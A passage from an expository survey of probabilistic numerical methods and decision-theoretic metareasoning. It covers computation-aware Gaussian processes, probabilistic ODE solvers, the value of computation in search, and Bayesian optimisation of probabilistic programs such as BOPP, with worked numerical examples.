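This is the ordinary Gaussian process formula with K̂⁻¹ replaced by a substitute that takes less computation. After i steps, the only matrix that needs inverting is i × i. Calculating either kind of uncertainty separately would take as much computation as the full solution, but calculating their sum takes little.

In the engineer's example, the prior standard deviation is 25 at every setting, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours. She now has exact results from runs on both sides of a new setting, and those two settings have a correlation of 0.36 with each other. The full update uses both results and leaves a variance of 294 at the new setting, or a standard deviation of 17. If the computer processes only one result and stops, the variance is 400 and the standard deviation is 20. Of that 400, 294 is mathematical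 uncertainty and 106 is computational uncertainty, which comes from stopping early. If the one step uses the sum of the two results instead, the variance is already 294, because the sum contains all the information in the data about the new setting.

Wenger and colleagues prove that the combined variance never increases as the computation continues. It also equals the largest squared error that the estimate can have over a class of functions defined by the covariance function. A Bayesian can therefore read it as a variance, and a classical analyst can read it as a worst-case bound. Both readings depend on choosing a suitable covariance function.

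The 2022 method takes time proportional to n², where n is the number of data points. Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, reduced this to time proportional to n by combining only some of the data points in each step and learning good combinations during training. They trained models on 1.8 million data points in a few hours on a single graphics processor. The full covariance table would have had about 3.2 trillion entries and taken up about 26 terabytes of memory.

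They compared their method with popular approximations, including one that replaces the data with a small set of artificial "inducing points". That approximation can give almost no uncertainty at an inducing point far from any data. This can't happen with the computation-aware method, because its variance is always at least that of the exact Gaussian process with the same settings. Its predictions were also competitive, and sometimes better. However, the guarantee covers only the error from unfinished computing, not the error from an unsuitable covariance function. It also treats the settings as known, though in practice the program estimates them from the data.

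In September 2026, Fifen, Karambal and Hennig (2026) applied the approach to a related problem in *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra*. They study the inverse of a large table A when a program can only multiply A by lists of numbers. The standard Lanczos algorithm starts from a list b and works within the directions spanned by b, Ab, A²b and so on. If it stops after m steps, the usual approximation to the inverse is exactly zero in every unexplored direction, even though the true inverse can be largest there. For example, if A stretches one direction by 100 and another by 1, its inverse scales them by 0.01 and 1, so a run that covers only the first direction misses 99% of the total.

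The correction has two parts. First, it keeps the connection between the explored directions and the rest, which is determined by the last number the algorithm computes. Second, it gives all the remaining directions the same variance, estimated with random probes. With N probes of l steps each, most of the computation is about m + Nl multiplications by A. The output is a normal distribution for the exact answer, and this distribution narrows to a point as m approaches the full dimension.

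They tested the corrected inverse on image-classifying neural networks, where it describes how uncertain the trained weights are. For a network with 11,878 weights, they could calculate the exact result for comparison. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. With 1,000 directions, the mismatch was 0.016, compared with 0.98 for the best competing method. The network's predictions hardly improved, though. Their average log loss was 0.250 with either the corrected or the exact inverse, and 0.261 when uncertainty about the weights was ignored.

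On a network with about 673,000 weights, a simpler baseline did better at first. It used an easily computed approximation in a few directions and the prior variance in all the others.

| Directions used | Mismatch, Lanczos correction | Mismatch, simpler baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.152 | 0.070 |
| 50 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| 200 | 0.009 | 0.031 |

Fifen and colleagues explain that they built A from only 200 training images, so its inverse had almost the form that the baseline assumes. Both network tests measure how well the corrected table replaces the exact one, not how often the true answers fall within the ranges given by the normal distribution.

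### Differential equations solved by filtering

A differential equation gives the slope of a curve at each point, and a solver traces the curve from a known start. Filters, which engineers developed to track moving objects from noisy measurements, can do this with probabilities. Used as a solver, a filter tracks the curve, and in place of measurements it uses the requirement that the slope agree with the equation.

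One step can be done by hand for the equation y′ = −y, with y = 1 at time 0. The step length h is 0.1, and the true value at the end of the step is 0.90484. The prior for the slope is a Wiener process with scale κ.

1. At the start, the value is 1 and the equation gives the slope as −1.
2. Following that slope for one step predicts a value of 0.9 and a slope of −1. The predicted value has variance κ²h³/3, the predicted slope has variance κ²h, and their covariance is κ²h²/2.
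3. At a value of 0.9, the equation gives a slope of −0.9. The predicted slope is therefore too low by 0.1.
4. The filter conditions on the slope being −0.9. This raises the value by 0.1 times the covariance divided by the slope's variance, or 0.1 × h/2 = 0.005. The new estimate is 0.905, with variance κ²(h³/3 − h³/4) = κ²h³/12.

Heun's method, a classical solver from the Runge–Kutta family, gives the same estimate of 0.905. The variance is the same as for one strip in the trapezoid example, because integrating the slope gives the value. If we fit κ to the one discrepancy of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.0029, about 18 times the actual error. This error bar is too wide for the same reason as before, and practical solvers use smoother priors. Hennig and colleagues describe a proof that suitable priors also reproduce other Runge–Kutta methods.

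Filters have been hard to apply to equations that are both stiff and large. In a stiff system, some parts change much faster than others, and a simple solver has to keep taking tiny steps even after the fast parts have died away. The hand calculation treated the slope at 0.9 as if it didn't depend on the value. This shortcut saves computation, but it fails on stiff systems. Stable filters account for this dependence with the Jacobian, a d × d table of how each of the d slopes responds to each of the d values. The computation per step grows as d³, so a system twice as large needs eight times as much.

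Bosch (2026) found a way to get both in *Stable and Scalable Probabilistic Numerical Solvers for Stiff and High-Dimensional ODEs*. His solver multiplies the Jacobian by vectors without ever writing it out, and solves the resulting linear system with an iterative method. It estimates the uncertainty from a few random samples and keeps only the covariances within each variable's own block. The computation per step then grows in proportion to d.

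Bosch tested the new filter on a model of how a population or gene spreads across a plane, which became a stiff system of 4,096 equations. The older stable filter took about an hour and three quarters at the loosest accuracy setting, while the new one took 27 minutes at the tightest. He also used it to solve a system of 125,000 equations. The new filter stayed stable in these experiments, although he has no proof that it always will. The results show that a filter can be fast and accurate on large stiff problems. The published comparisons cover running time and errors in the estimate, but not whether the stated uncertainties were right, which Bosch leaves for later work.

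### Passing uncertainty from one calculation to the next

Computing a standard deviation for an answer takes extra work, but supporters say it is useful in three ways. A program can pass it to the next calculation along with the answer, and can use it to help decide when to stop and what to evaluate next.

A chain of two computations shows why it is useful to pass uncertainty from one step to the next. Suppose the steps have independent errors that add, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1. The error in the result then has a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.316. Making the second step ten times as accurate reduces this only to 0.300, so the computing time should go to the first step. Hennig and colleagues imagined a machine that fits a model, predicts with it and chooses actions, with each numerical routine passing a distribution to the next. The machine could then direct computing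 time to whichever routine was causing most of the error. They called this application promising but distant.

Researchers have since demonstrated parts of this. The computation-aware methods carry a linear solver's uncertainty into the predictions of a Gaussian process. *Prob-GParareal* (Gattiglio, Grigoryeva and Tamborrino, 2025) carries numerical uncertainty through time in a differential equation. The method divides the period into intervals, runs a fast solver through them in sequence, and runs an accurate solver on many intervals in parallel. A Gaussian process learns the difference between the two solvers. To forecast, the program draws a possible state at the start of an interval, applies the fast solver, adds a random draw of the correction, and moves on to the next interval. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible outcomes. Sampling avoids the linear approximations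 that filters use, which represent chaotic systems poorly.

In these examples, uncertainty passes between parts of one method. The 2015 proposal was for integration, optimisation and differential equation routines to exchange uncertainty freely, which requires all of them to be calibrated. If one routine overstates its error sixfold, as the trapezoid rule did for x², the machine will spend time improving the wrong step.

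Hennig and his co-authors also demonstrated a more modest kind of sharing when removing atmospheric blur from a series of astronomical images, which required solving 40 similar linear systems in a row. Starting each solution from the posterior mean of the previous one cut the initial error by about a factor of ten and reduced the number of steps. This technique does not depend on the standard deviations. Numerical analysts already knew it under another name, as Hennig and his co-authors acknowledge, though they had needed a specialised derivation to find it.

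### Deciding when to stop

General-purpose routines tend to run until they reach a high precision that the user may not need. With a trustworthy standard deviation, a program could stop as soon as the answer was good enough. Suppose a user wants the integral of x² to within 0.0001 and stops the Wiener process method when its fitted standard deviation falls below that. The method stops at 224 strips, but 41 would have been enough. With θ = 1, it would stop at 2,887. The classical error estimate from doubling the strips is exact for this function and, starting from 10 strips, would stop at 80, so it gives the better stopping rule in this example.

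Work on parallel solvers provides better evidence. Gattiglio and colleagues let users stop a computation when the variance falls below a threshold or the computing budget runs out. They report that forecasts stayed well calibrated after early stopping on their test problems, which included chaotic and stiff systems. This evidence is relevant because a stopping rule works only if the stated error is accurate while the answer is still rough.

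### Choosing the next evaluation

*The Uncertain Nature of Computation* departs furthest from older numerical analysis in its rule for choosing computations. It treats an algorithm as an agent, meaning something that gathers data and selects actions to reach a goal. For an integral, the goal might be to minimize the posterior variance.

Under the Wiener prior, the familiar equally spaced grid is best. Each strip contributes variance in proportion to the cube of its width, so with θ = 1, two strips of width 0.5 give a total variance of 0.021, while strips of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.043. The variance doesn't depend on the function values, so a program could plan the whole grid before evaluating anything. Choosing points during the computation helps only when earlier results can change which points are worth evaluating next.

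WSABI, a Bayesian quadrature method from 2014, is designed for functions that are never negative. It models the square root of the function, which makes the uncertainty depend on the values found so far. It then evaluates the function where doing so should reduce the uncertainty most. Hennig and colleagues tested it on simulated measurements of a star's motion, like those the Gaia satellite collects. The task was to calculate how well a model with two planets explained the data, which meant integrating over 19 unknown quantities. The reference answer came from a Monte Carlo run with a million samples.

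WSABI approached that answer much faster than two Monte Carlo methods in actual running time, including the time spent choosing points. A simpler Bayesian quadrature method that used randomly drawn points did about as well as plain Monte Carlo, and Hennig and his co-authors took this as a sign that the choice of points was crucial. The comparison is the strongest practical result in their paper, but it covers only one problem. The two Bayesian methods also had different priors, and only WSABI's used the fact that the function is never negative, so the test can't separate the benefit of choosing points well from the benefit of a better prior.

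## The view that computations are actions with uncertain results

WSABI evaluates a function wherever that should reduce its uncertainty most, which makes sense if the user wants the integral for its own sake. If she is computing in order to choose between actions, a computation helps her only if the result might change her choice, and it helps more when the change would be worth more. It also takes time, so she can treat it as an action whose uncertain benefit has to be weighed against that time. Before running it, she has to judge it by the results she expects and how likely each one is, which is the decision-theoretic reason for assigning probabilities to outputs.

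She could do without the probabilities by fixing the order of her computations in advance. Classical game-playing programs did this, examining sequences of moves in a set order to a set depth. Hay and colleagues point out that this often wastes time on moves that are unpromising or highly predictable.

Choosing the computation that reduces uncertainty most can also go badly wrong. Suppose one of options A and B pays 0.500 and the other pays 0.501, but she doesn't know which is which. Option C pays 10 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. She has time for one computation before choosing an option. In the table, a bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

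| Computation | Information about which option is best | Gain in expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which of A and B pays more | 0.99 bits | 0.0005 |
| Find out what C pays | 0.08 bits | 0.095 |

The first computation gives her about twelve times as much information, but the second is worth 190 times as much. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large. He also shows that the two measures agree exactly if the final task is to state probabilities and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth.

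### From the value of information to the value of computation

In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard worked out that a piece of information is worth the expected payoff of choosing after you learn it, minus the expected payoff of choosing now. Howard was thinking of facts about the outside world, such as a rival's bid for a contract. Two years later James Matheson applied the same idea to analysis and computation, which made choosing what to calculate a decision problem too. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, independently proposed in 1968 that a chess program could control its search this way. He later used the term "Type II rationality" for making the best possible decisions about one's own thinking before acting.

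In 1987, Eric Horvitz was building systems to advise doctors, and the exact probability calculations they needed could take longer than a patient could wait. *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* divides the value of a computation into the improvement in the decision and the drawbacks of reaching it, which include delay and even a doctor's difficulty in understanding the system's reasoning. The net value of further computation is the improvement minus the added drawbacks.

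This can make a rough method the right choice even for someone who accepts all of probability theory. If an exact diagnosis would improve the expected outcome by 10 but the delay would worsen it by 12, its net value is −2. A rough diagnosis that improves the outcome by 6, with a delay that worsens it by 1, has a net value of 5. Horvitz wanted programs to have estimates of how quickly each of their methods tends to improve its answer, so that they could make this comparison.

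In *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989), Horvitz, Gregory Cooper and David Heckerman made the forecast explicit by defining the expected value of computation in terms of the probability distributions a reasoner might hold afterwards, each weighted by its likelihood. The reasoner therefore has to predict its own later probabilities in order to value a computation.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the theory into a way of choosing single steps of a search. A game program has a current best move, with an estimated value of α, and is considering a computation that would revise its estimate of another move. Let p(x) be the probability density of the revised estimate. The expected benefit is

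∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x above α.

With a normal density, this is the formula that gave the value of running a simulation when a safe alternative was worth 60. A computation about the current best move instead has value because that move might turn out worse than the runner-up. If no result could change the chosen move, the computation has no benefit and the program can skip it.

The formula assumes that the program will act immediately after this one step. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call this the single-step assumption and show that it is "untenable in general". Their program still soundly beat a standard search at the board game Othello, even though the standard search used alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the result.

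In 1990 Russell refined the program so that it could estimate the value of examining a single reply to a move instead of all replies at once. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* reports that the program won six games to two against an alpha-beta search six moves deep. It examined about 76,000 positions, while its opponent examined 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to measure playing strength, but a sixtyfold difference in positions is unlikely to be due to luck. The position counts do not include the time the program spent estimating the value of its computations. Its probabilities came from statistics on how the values of Othello positions change when a program looks one move further, so the researchers could use many earlier computations to forecast new ones.

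Russell and Wefald's 1991 work also defined the value of a computation without the single-step assumption. As Callaway and colleagues restate it in *Learning to select computations* (2017), this value is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence of computations. The agent stops when no computation has a positive value. This is the right quantity, but calculating it requires planning every later computation too.

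### The metalevel decision problem

Choosing a real action is the object-level problem, and choosing what to compute first is the metalevel problem. Hay and colleagues gave the metalevel problem a precise form in 2012. It has four parts:

1. There are k options with unknown utilities U₁, …, Uₖ. The reasoner has a joint probability distribution over them.
2. There is a set of computations. Each is a random variable whose value is the computation's result, and the joint distribution covers these results as well as the utilities.
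3. Each computation costs c, measured in the same units as the utilities.
4. A policy looks at the results so far and either picks another computation or stops. On stopping, the reasoner takes the option with the highest expected utility given those results.

If N is the number of computations performed and μᵢ is the expected utility of option i when the reasoner stops, the value of a policy is

E[max μᵢ − cN].

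Let V(s) be the value the reasoner can expect from following the best policy after seeing the list of results s. V(s) is the larger of max μᵢ, the value of stopping now, and −c plus the expected value of V after one more result from the best available computation. That expected value is undefined unless she has a probability for every result the computation might return, so without these probabilities she can't compare continuing with stopping.

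The computations can be random simulations or deterministic programs, and Tuisov says the same of his more general version. Both versions treat a computation as a black box, so they leave out anything the reasoner could deduce from the code.

### The first simulation, worked by hand

Suppose a reasoner has two options. The first has a known expected utility of 1/2. The second is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so its expected utility is also 1/2. The reasoner can simulate the second option.

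The first simulation succeeds with probability 1/2. A success raises her estimate for the second option to 2/3, by the rule (r + 1)/(n + 2), and she takes that option. A failure lowers the estimate to 1/3, and she takes the first option for 1/2. Her expected utility with the simulation is the average of 2/3 and 1/2, which is 7/12, compared with 6/12 without it. The simulation is therefore worth 1/12, and she should run it if it costs less than that.

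Her estimate stays the same on average, since 2/3 and 1/3 average to the 1/2 she started with. She gains only because she can choose after seeing the result.

She could also commit to several simulations at once. Under the uniform prior, every possible number of successes is equally likely. After three simulations, for example, her estimate is 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 or 4/5. She takes the known option in the first two cases, so her expected utility is the average of 1/2, 1/2, 3/5 and 4/5, which is 0.6.

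| Simulations, fixed in advance | Expected gain | Gain after paying 0.001 for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0823 |
| 3 | 0.1000 | 0.0970 |
| 9 | 0.1136 | 0.1046 |
| 99 | 0.1238 | 0.0248 |

With this penalty for computing, nine is the best number to commit to. A reasoner who can stop whenever she likes does at least as well, because she can give up early on an option that keeps failing.

### How long should she go on?

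Hay and colleagues prove that, for every problem of this kind, the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of each computation. The proof is short. The reasoner could stop at once and take the option that looks best now, so the best policy must be worth at least that much. No set of results can improve her choice by more than full knowledge would. If the expected cost, c times the expected number of computations, exceeded the value of full knowledge, she would do better to stop at once.

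In the example, full knowledge means knowing the success rate, because simulations can reveal nothing more. The rate exceeds 1/2 half the time, and when it does the excess averages 1/4, so full knowledge is worth 1/8. If each simulation reduces her payoff by 0.001, she should expect to run at most 125. The best policy must also stop eventually, because a policy with an infinite expected number of computations would have an infinite expected loss and only a limited benefit.

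That limits the average. For one unknown option compared with a known option worth λ, there is also a ceiling on the actual number:

λ(1 − λ)/c − 3.

To see why, suppose she has run n simulations and her estimate is μ. One more success would raise it by (1 − μ)/(n + 3), and one more failure would lower it by μ/(n + 3). These steps shrink as n grows because each new result is averaged with more old ones. The next simulation is worth most when μ equals λ, because even slight evidence then decides between the options. In that case it succeeds with probability λ, and a success puts the unknown option ahead by (1 − λ)/(n + 3). The simulation's value is therefore at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3). With λ = 1/2 and n = 0, this bound is the 1/12 found above.

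Once n reaches λ(1 − λ)/c − 3, the expected gain from one more simulation is at most c. The same holds for every later simulation, because n only increases. A long run of simulations can't be worthwhile either, because its total expected gain is the sum of the expected gains at each step, none of which exceeds c.

| Cost c | Most simulations, λ = 1/2 | Most simulations, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22 | 6 |
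| 0.001 | 247 | 87 |
| 0.0001 | 2,497 | 897 |

The limit of 247 simulations is far more than she would normally need, since committing to nine was already a good plan at a cost of 0.001 per simulation. But the limit makes the problem finite. There are 30,876 possible combinations of successes and failures, and a computer can find the best policy by working backwards from the longest runs. The planning work grows with 1/c², where c is the cost per simulation, so a cost ten times lower requires about a hundred times as much planning. Hay and colleagues recommend exact planning when each simulation has a high cost or the decision is critical. Planning is also shortest in these cases relative to what it controls.

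### Looking one step ahead

Planning every later computation is usually infeasible. A common shortcut is the one-step-ahead, or myopic, policy, which applies Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption again after each result. The reasoner estimates what each computation would be worth if she had to act immediately afterwards. If the best one is worth more than the time and other resources it would use, she performs it and repeats the process.

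This policy never computes when the best policy would stop. It computes only when one more computation followed by a decision beats deciding now, and in that case stopping can't be the best choice. But it can stop too early, because it often takes more than one result to change a decision.

In the example, her estimate is 2/3 after one success. A second success would raise it to 3/4, and a failure would lower it to 1/2, which only ties with the known option, so she would gain nothing by switching. After one failure, her estimate is 1/3, and a success would only raise it to 1/2, which is also a tie. The second simulation therefore has no value by itself, and a reasoner who looks one step ahead stops after the first, however little the next one reduces her payoff. If each simulation subtracts 0.001 from her payoff, her expected net gain is 0.0823 from running one, compared with 0.1046 from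 running nine.

Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the blinkered policy. For each option, the reasoner works out the best plan assuming that all further computations will concern that option. She then carries out the first step of the most valuable plan. This fixes the error in the example, which has only one unknown option to study. Planning also stays manageable with many options, because she solves a separate small problem for each. The value the policy assigns to a computation always lies between the one-step value and the true value.

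Sezener defends a greedy policy in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018). He proves that the policy is optimal when only one computation remains. If the reasoner knows the distributions the results come from, the expected loss from a wrong final choice also shrinks to zero as the number of computations grows. This supports using the policy to choose computations, but it doesn't solve the problem of stopping too soon, because it concerns the limit of endless computing.

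### A sensible run of computations with no upper limit

Hay and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. They change the prior so that the unknown success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability, while the known option is still worth 1/2.

Each simulated success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each failure halves them. Only the number of successes minus the number of failures matters, so a reasoner with ten of each has the same odds as at the start, and if simulating was worthwhile then, it still is. Under the uniform prior, by contrast, ten successes and ten failures would be good evidence that the rate is near 1/2, and she would stop simulating.

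Suppose each simulation reduces her payoff by 0.005. Her best policy is to keep simulating until successes and failures differ by two. If successes lead, the estimate is 0.6 and she takes the unknown option; otherwise she takes the known one. The two outcomes are equally likely, so her expected payoff before these deductions is 0.55.

If one of two simulations succeeds and the other fails, she is back where she started. The probability of this is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, whichever rate is true. (The 2012 paper gives 1/3, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The expected number of simulations is 2/(1 − 4/9) = 3.6, which lowers her expected payoff by 0.018, to 0.532. A reasoner who looked only one step ahead would again stop after one simulation, with 0.523.

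The chance that the run lasts beyond 2m simulations is (4/9)ᵐ. This is about 3 in 10,000 for 20 simulations and never reaches zero, so the number of simulations has no upper limit, though the run ends with probability one. Full knowledge of the rate was worth 1/12 at the outset, or about 0.083, and 17 simulations cost 0.085. In about one run in 660, she will therefore spend more than that knowledge was worth. Each step will still have been right when she took it, because money already spent doesn't affect whether the next simulation is worthwhile. This doesn't contradict the general theorem, which limits only the average.

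### Why no fixed score can rank the computations

John Gittins showed in 1979 that many bandit problems, in which every trial earns its real payoff, can be solved by giving each option a score based only on what is known about that option and always trying the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues prove, using an example with three options, that such a score need not exist for choosing computations.

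Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case. Option 3 has a known value λ. The reasoner can find out exactly what option 1 or option 2 is worth by giving up 0.2 for each. If she checks neither, she takes option 2, which has a mean of 1, unless λ is greater than 1.

Take λ = 0 first, and suppose she looks at option 1.

- If it is worth 1.5, she takes it. Looking at option 2 as well would raise her expected payoff to 1.625, but after paying 0.2 she would have only 1.425.
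- If it is worth −1.5, she takes option 2 unseen, for an expected 1. Looking at it first couldn't change her mind, since even 0.25 is better than 0.

The average is 1.25, or 1.05 after paying for the look. Now suppose she looks at option 2 first.

- If it is worth 1.75, she takes it, because nothing can beat it.
- If it is worth 0.25, she pays to look at option 1. She gets 1.5 or falls back on 0.25, which is 0.875 on average and 0.675 after the second payment.

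The average is 1.2125, or 1.0125 after subtracting 0.2 for the first look. Looking at option 1 first is better. Repeating the calculation with λ = 1 reverses the order.

| Value of option 3 | Stop at once | Look at option 1 first | Look at option 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.0125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1375 | 1.2 |

Options 1 and 2 are the same in both rows, so a score based on each option alone would rank them the same way in both. The better fallback makes it useful to know about option 2, because if option 2 is worth only 0.25, she can now take the fallback, worth 1, instead. The order switches when λ passes 0.4.

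A one-step-ahead reasoner compares each option with its best rival, so she takes the fallback into account. She makes the right first choice in both rows. But she switches to option 2 only when λ passes 0.75, so she looks at the wrong option first when λ is between 0.4 and 0.75.

Hay and colleagues prove that the fallback values λ for which she should compute before acting always form a single unbroken range. In this example, the range is everything below 1.35.

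### A correct prior

These theorems treat the reasoner's probabilities as correct. One consequence is that a free computation can't lower her expected payoff. Tuisov gives the standard proof, which is that she can always ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. But this expected payoff is calculated from her own probabilities.

Suppose she holds the uniform prior, but the unknown success rate is always 0.4 in the class of problems she faces. She runs one simulation. If it succeeds, which happens 40% of the time, she believes the option is worth 2/3 and takes it, though it is worth only 0.4. Otherwise she takes the known option, worth 1/2. Her average payoff is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.46. She expects the simulation to raise her average payoff by 0.083, but it lowers it by 0.04 from the 0.5 she would get without it, even before counting the computation it uses. A long series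 of simulations would correct her belief.

Two reasonable priors can also lead to different decisions about whether to compute at all. The first simulation is worth 1/12 under the uniform prior but only 1/36 under a prior that the rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, although the option's mean is 1/2 in both cases. If simulating lowers the payoff by an amount between 1/36 and 1/12, a reasoner with the uniform prior should simulate, and one with the second prior should act immediately. The decision therefore depends on the prior's shape as well as its mean, so someone has to justify the shape.

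For Othello, Russell had statistics from earlier searches. Hay and colleagues acknowledge that in many applications, including Go, no prior is available. In those cases, they replace the value of a simulation with an upper bound that holds for any distribution of outcomes within a known range. The bound uses the results of earlier simulations but needs no prior over the success rates.

### A known and constant cost

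The other main assumption is that every computation costs the same known amount, in the same units as the payoff. Hay and colleagues call the fixed cost a simplification. It fails whenever a program takes time to set up. Suppose in the example that the first simulation costs 0.1, because someone has to load the data and compile the code, and later ones cost 0.001. The first is worth only 0.083 by itself, so a reasoner that looks one step ahead never starts. Nine simulations together gain 0.1136 and cost 0.108, so running all nine would have been better than not starting. The ceiling on the number of simulations also depends on the fixed cost. If the cost of each simulation fell as fast as its informativeness, the argument for stopping at 247 would no longer work.

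Horvitz stressed that in an emergency nobody knows exactly how much harm a minute's delay for computation will do, so his reasoner would have to assign probabilities to that harm as well.

Tuisov's version lets the time a computation takes depend on everything computed so far, so it can account for set-up time. It also allows goals that don't require converting computing time into units of payoff. A user can ask for the best decision within a fixed limit on total computing time, or for a provably correct answer with the least expected computing time. Tuisov points out that always choosing the computation with the most value per unit of time, a popular rule under a fixed limit, isn't the best policy in general. None of these versions counts the effort of choosing which computations to run, and he notes that finding the best policy is generally as hard as solving the original search problem.

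## The view that a cheap model should stand in for an expensive program

An engineer who wants the best setting for a simulation may have time for only a few dozen runs. A Gaussian process fitted to the runs she has done can predict the output at thousands of other settings in seconds. Supporters of Bayesian optimisation argue that she should search this model and run the simulation only where the model gives a good chance of a better result.

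### Expected improvement

Bayesian optimisation repeats four steps:

1. Fit a probabilistic model, called a surrogate, to the results so far.
2. Use the surrogate to score every candidate setting.
3. Run the program at the setting with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data and start again.

A common score is the expected improvement, the average amount by which a run would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero improvement. The earlier formula for the gain from running a simulation gives this score if the best result so far replaces the safe option. If that result is b and the surrogate predicts mean μ and standard deviation s at a setting, the z in the formula becomes (b − μ)/s. Like the myopic policy, the score covers only the next run.

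Suppose the engineer's settings lie in a row. As before, the prior mean is 35, the prior standard deviation is 25, and the correlation is 0.6 between neighbours and 0.36 between settings two steps apart. Her only run returned 60.

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step away | 50 | 20 | 3.96 |
| Two steps away | 44 | 23.3 | 3.41 |
| Far away | 35 | 25 | 2.08 |

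She tries the neighbour on the right. If it returns 70, the next setting to the right scores 2.86 and the untried neighbour on the left scores 1.67, so she keeps going right. If it returns 40, those scores become 1.37 and 3.96, so she tries the left neighbour instead. A distant setting always has some chance of being tried because its spread is wide.

### A program for heating a house

A probabilistic program is ordinary code with two extra instructions. "Sample" draws a random value, and "observe" weights the run by how well the drawn values account for some data. Inference software runs the program many times, and the average weight estimates the probability of the data under the model, called the marginal likelihood or evidence.

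Rainforth and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulated house that has four connected rooms, a radiator in each, and a fixed budget of heating power. Morning sun of unpredictable strength warms one side. The aim is to divide the power so that eight points in the house stay at similar temperatures. Their program works as follows:

1. Draw the strength of the sun.
2. Draw the four radiators' shares of the power, which must add up to 1.
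3. Run Energy2D, a deterministic simulator of heat flow.
4. Weight the run by how even the temperatures are, using a normal density with a standard deviation of 0.8°C.

If the temperatures at one moment have a standard deviation of 0.8°C, the weight is 61% of what it would be if they were all equal. With a standard deviation of 1.6°C, it is 14%.

The user wants one set of shares that works across all the weather she might get. Let θ be the shares, X the sun and Y the target of even temperatures. The task is to find the θ that maximises

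p(Y, θ) = ∫ p(Y, X, θ) dX.

Statisticians call this marginal maximum a posteriori estimation. The integral matters because a search for the single most probable combination of design and weather can pick a design that works only in favorable weather. Suppose sunny and cloudy mornings are equally likely. Design A has a weight of 0.9 in sun and 0.1 under cloud, and design B has 0.6 in both. The best single combination is A in sun, but B has the higher average, 0.6 compared with 0.5.

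The answer also depends on how the user turns her wishes into weights. With one temperature reading per morning, a design that heats the house perfectly on half of mornings and leaves a spread of 5°C on the rest has an average weight of 0.50. A design with a spread of 1°C every morning averages 0.46. The method would therefore choose the erratic design, because a bad enough morning already has a weight close to zero and making it worse barely lowers the average. Rainforth and colleagues leave minimising risk to future work.

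### How BOPP uses the program's code

Their system is called BOPP, short for Bayesian optimization for probabilistic programs. It rewrites the user's program into three new ones.

The first new program estimates the target at a fixed input. To create it, BOPP replaces the "sample" statement for the shares with an "observe" statement at a chosen value. The software can then draw many values for the sun's strength, simulate the house for each, and average the weights. BOPP models the logarithm of this average because a Gaussian process can take negative values and the probabilities may vary by many orders of magnitude.

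The second sets the scale. A user of a standard package has to specify the range of each input, but BOPP finds the ranges by running the program with its "observe" statements removed. These runs take little time because they stop as soon as the shares have their values, before the simulator starts. BOPP then rescales inputs and outputs to lie between −1 and 1, so it can use one prior for every problem over the Gaussian process's settings, such as how quickly correlation falls with distance. It stretches the scale if later points fall outside that range.

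Some variables have no upper or lower limit, and a Gaussian process is always uncertain far from its data, so expected improvement could send the search further and further out. BOPP prevents this through the prior mean. Let r be a setting's distance from the centre, R the greatest distance reached so far, and L an outer limit, by default 1.5R. The prior mean is 0 up to R, and beyond it is

log((L − r)/(L − R)) + (r − R)/(L − R),

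which falls from 0 at R to minus infinity at L. (The published formula has r − R in the first numerator. That would make the mean rise with distance, so it is presumably a misprint.) The search can still move outwards, since R grows whenever a run lands beyond it.

The third new program chooses the next setting. The radiator shares must add up to 1, and an optimiser that picked four numbers independently would almost never satisfy this rule. BOPP generates candidates with the user's own code, so every candidate satisfies the rule, and then weights each one by its expected improvement.

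The method requires every run to draw each optimised variable exactly once, directly from a "sample" statement. The early stop saves little if the program does most of its computation before drawing those variables.

BOPP therefore makes some use of the code, whereas most Bayesian optimisation treats the program as a black box. But it uses the code only to determine which inputs are allowed and roughly how large they are. It still predicts the output from earlier runs, so two programs with the same input ranges and the same results so far would get the same predictions.

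### Ignorance of the function and noise in the runs

For any fixed shares, p(Y, θ) is a definite number. BOPP's estimate of it is uncertain partly because BOPP has tried few settings, and partly because each trial averages a limited number of random draws. In the Gaussian process formulas, the covariance function k describes the uncertainty from having tried few settings, and σ² describes the noise from the random draws. Repeating a run reduces only the noise. The next table uses the engineer's prior and adds noise with a standard deviation of 10.

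| Runs at one setting | Standard deviation there | Standard deviation at a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 20.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 20.0 |

Three more runs at the same setting hardly help her predict the neighbour, so she would learn more about it by running it once.

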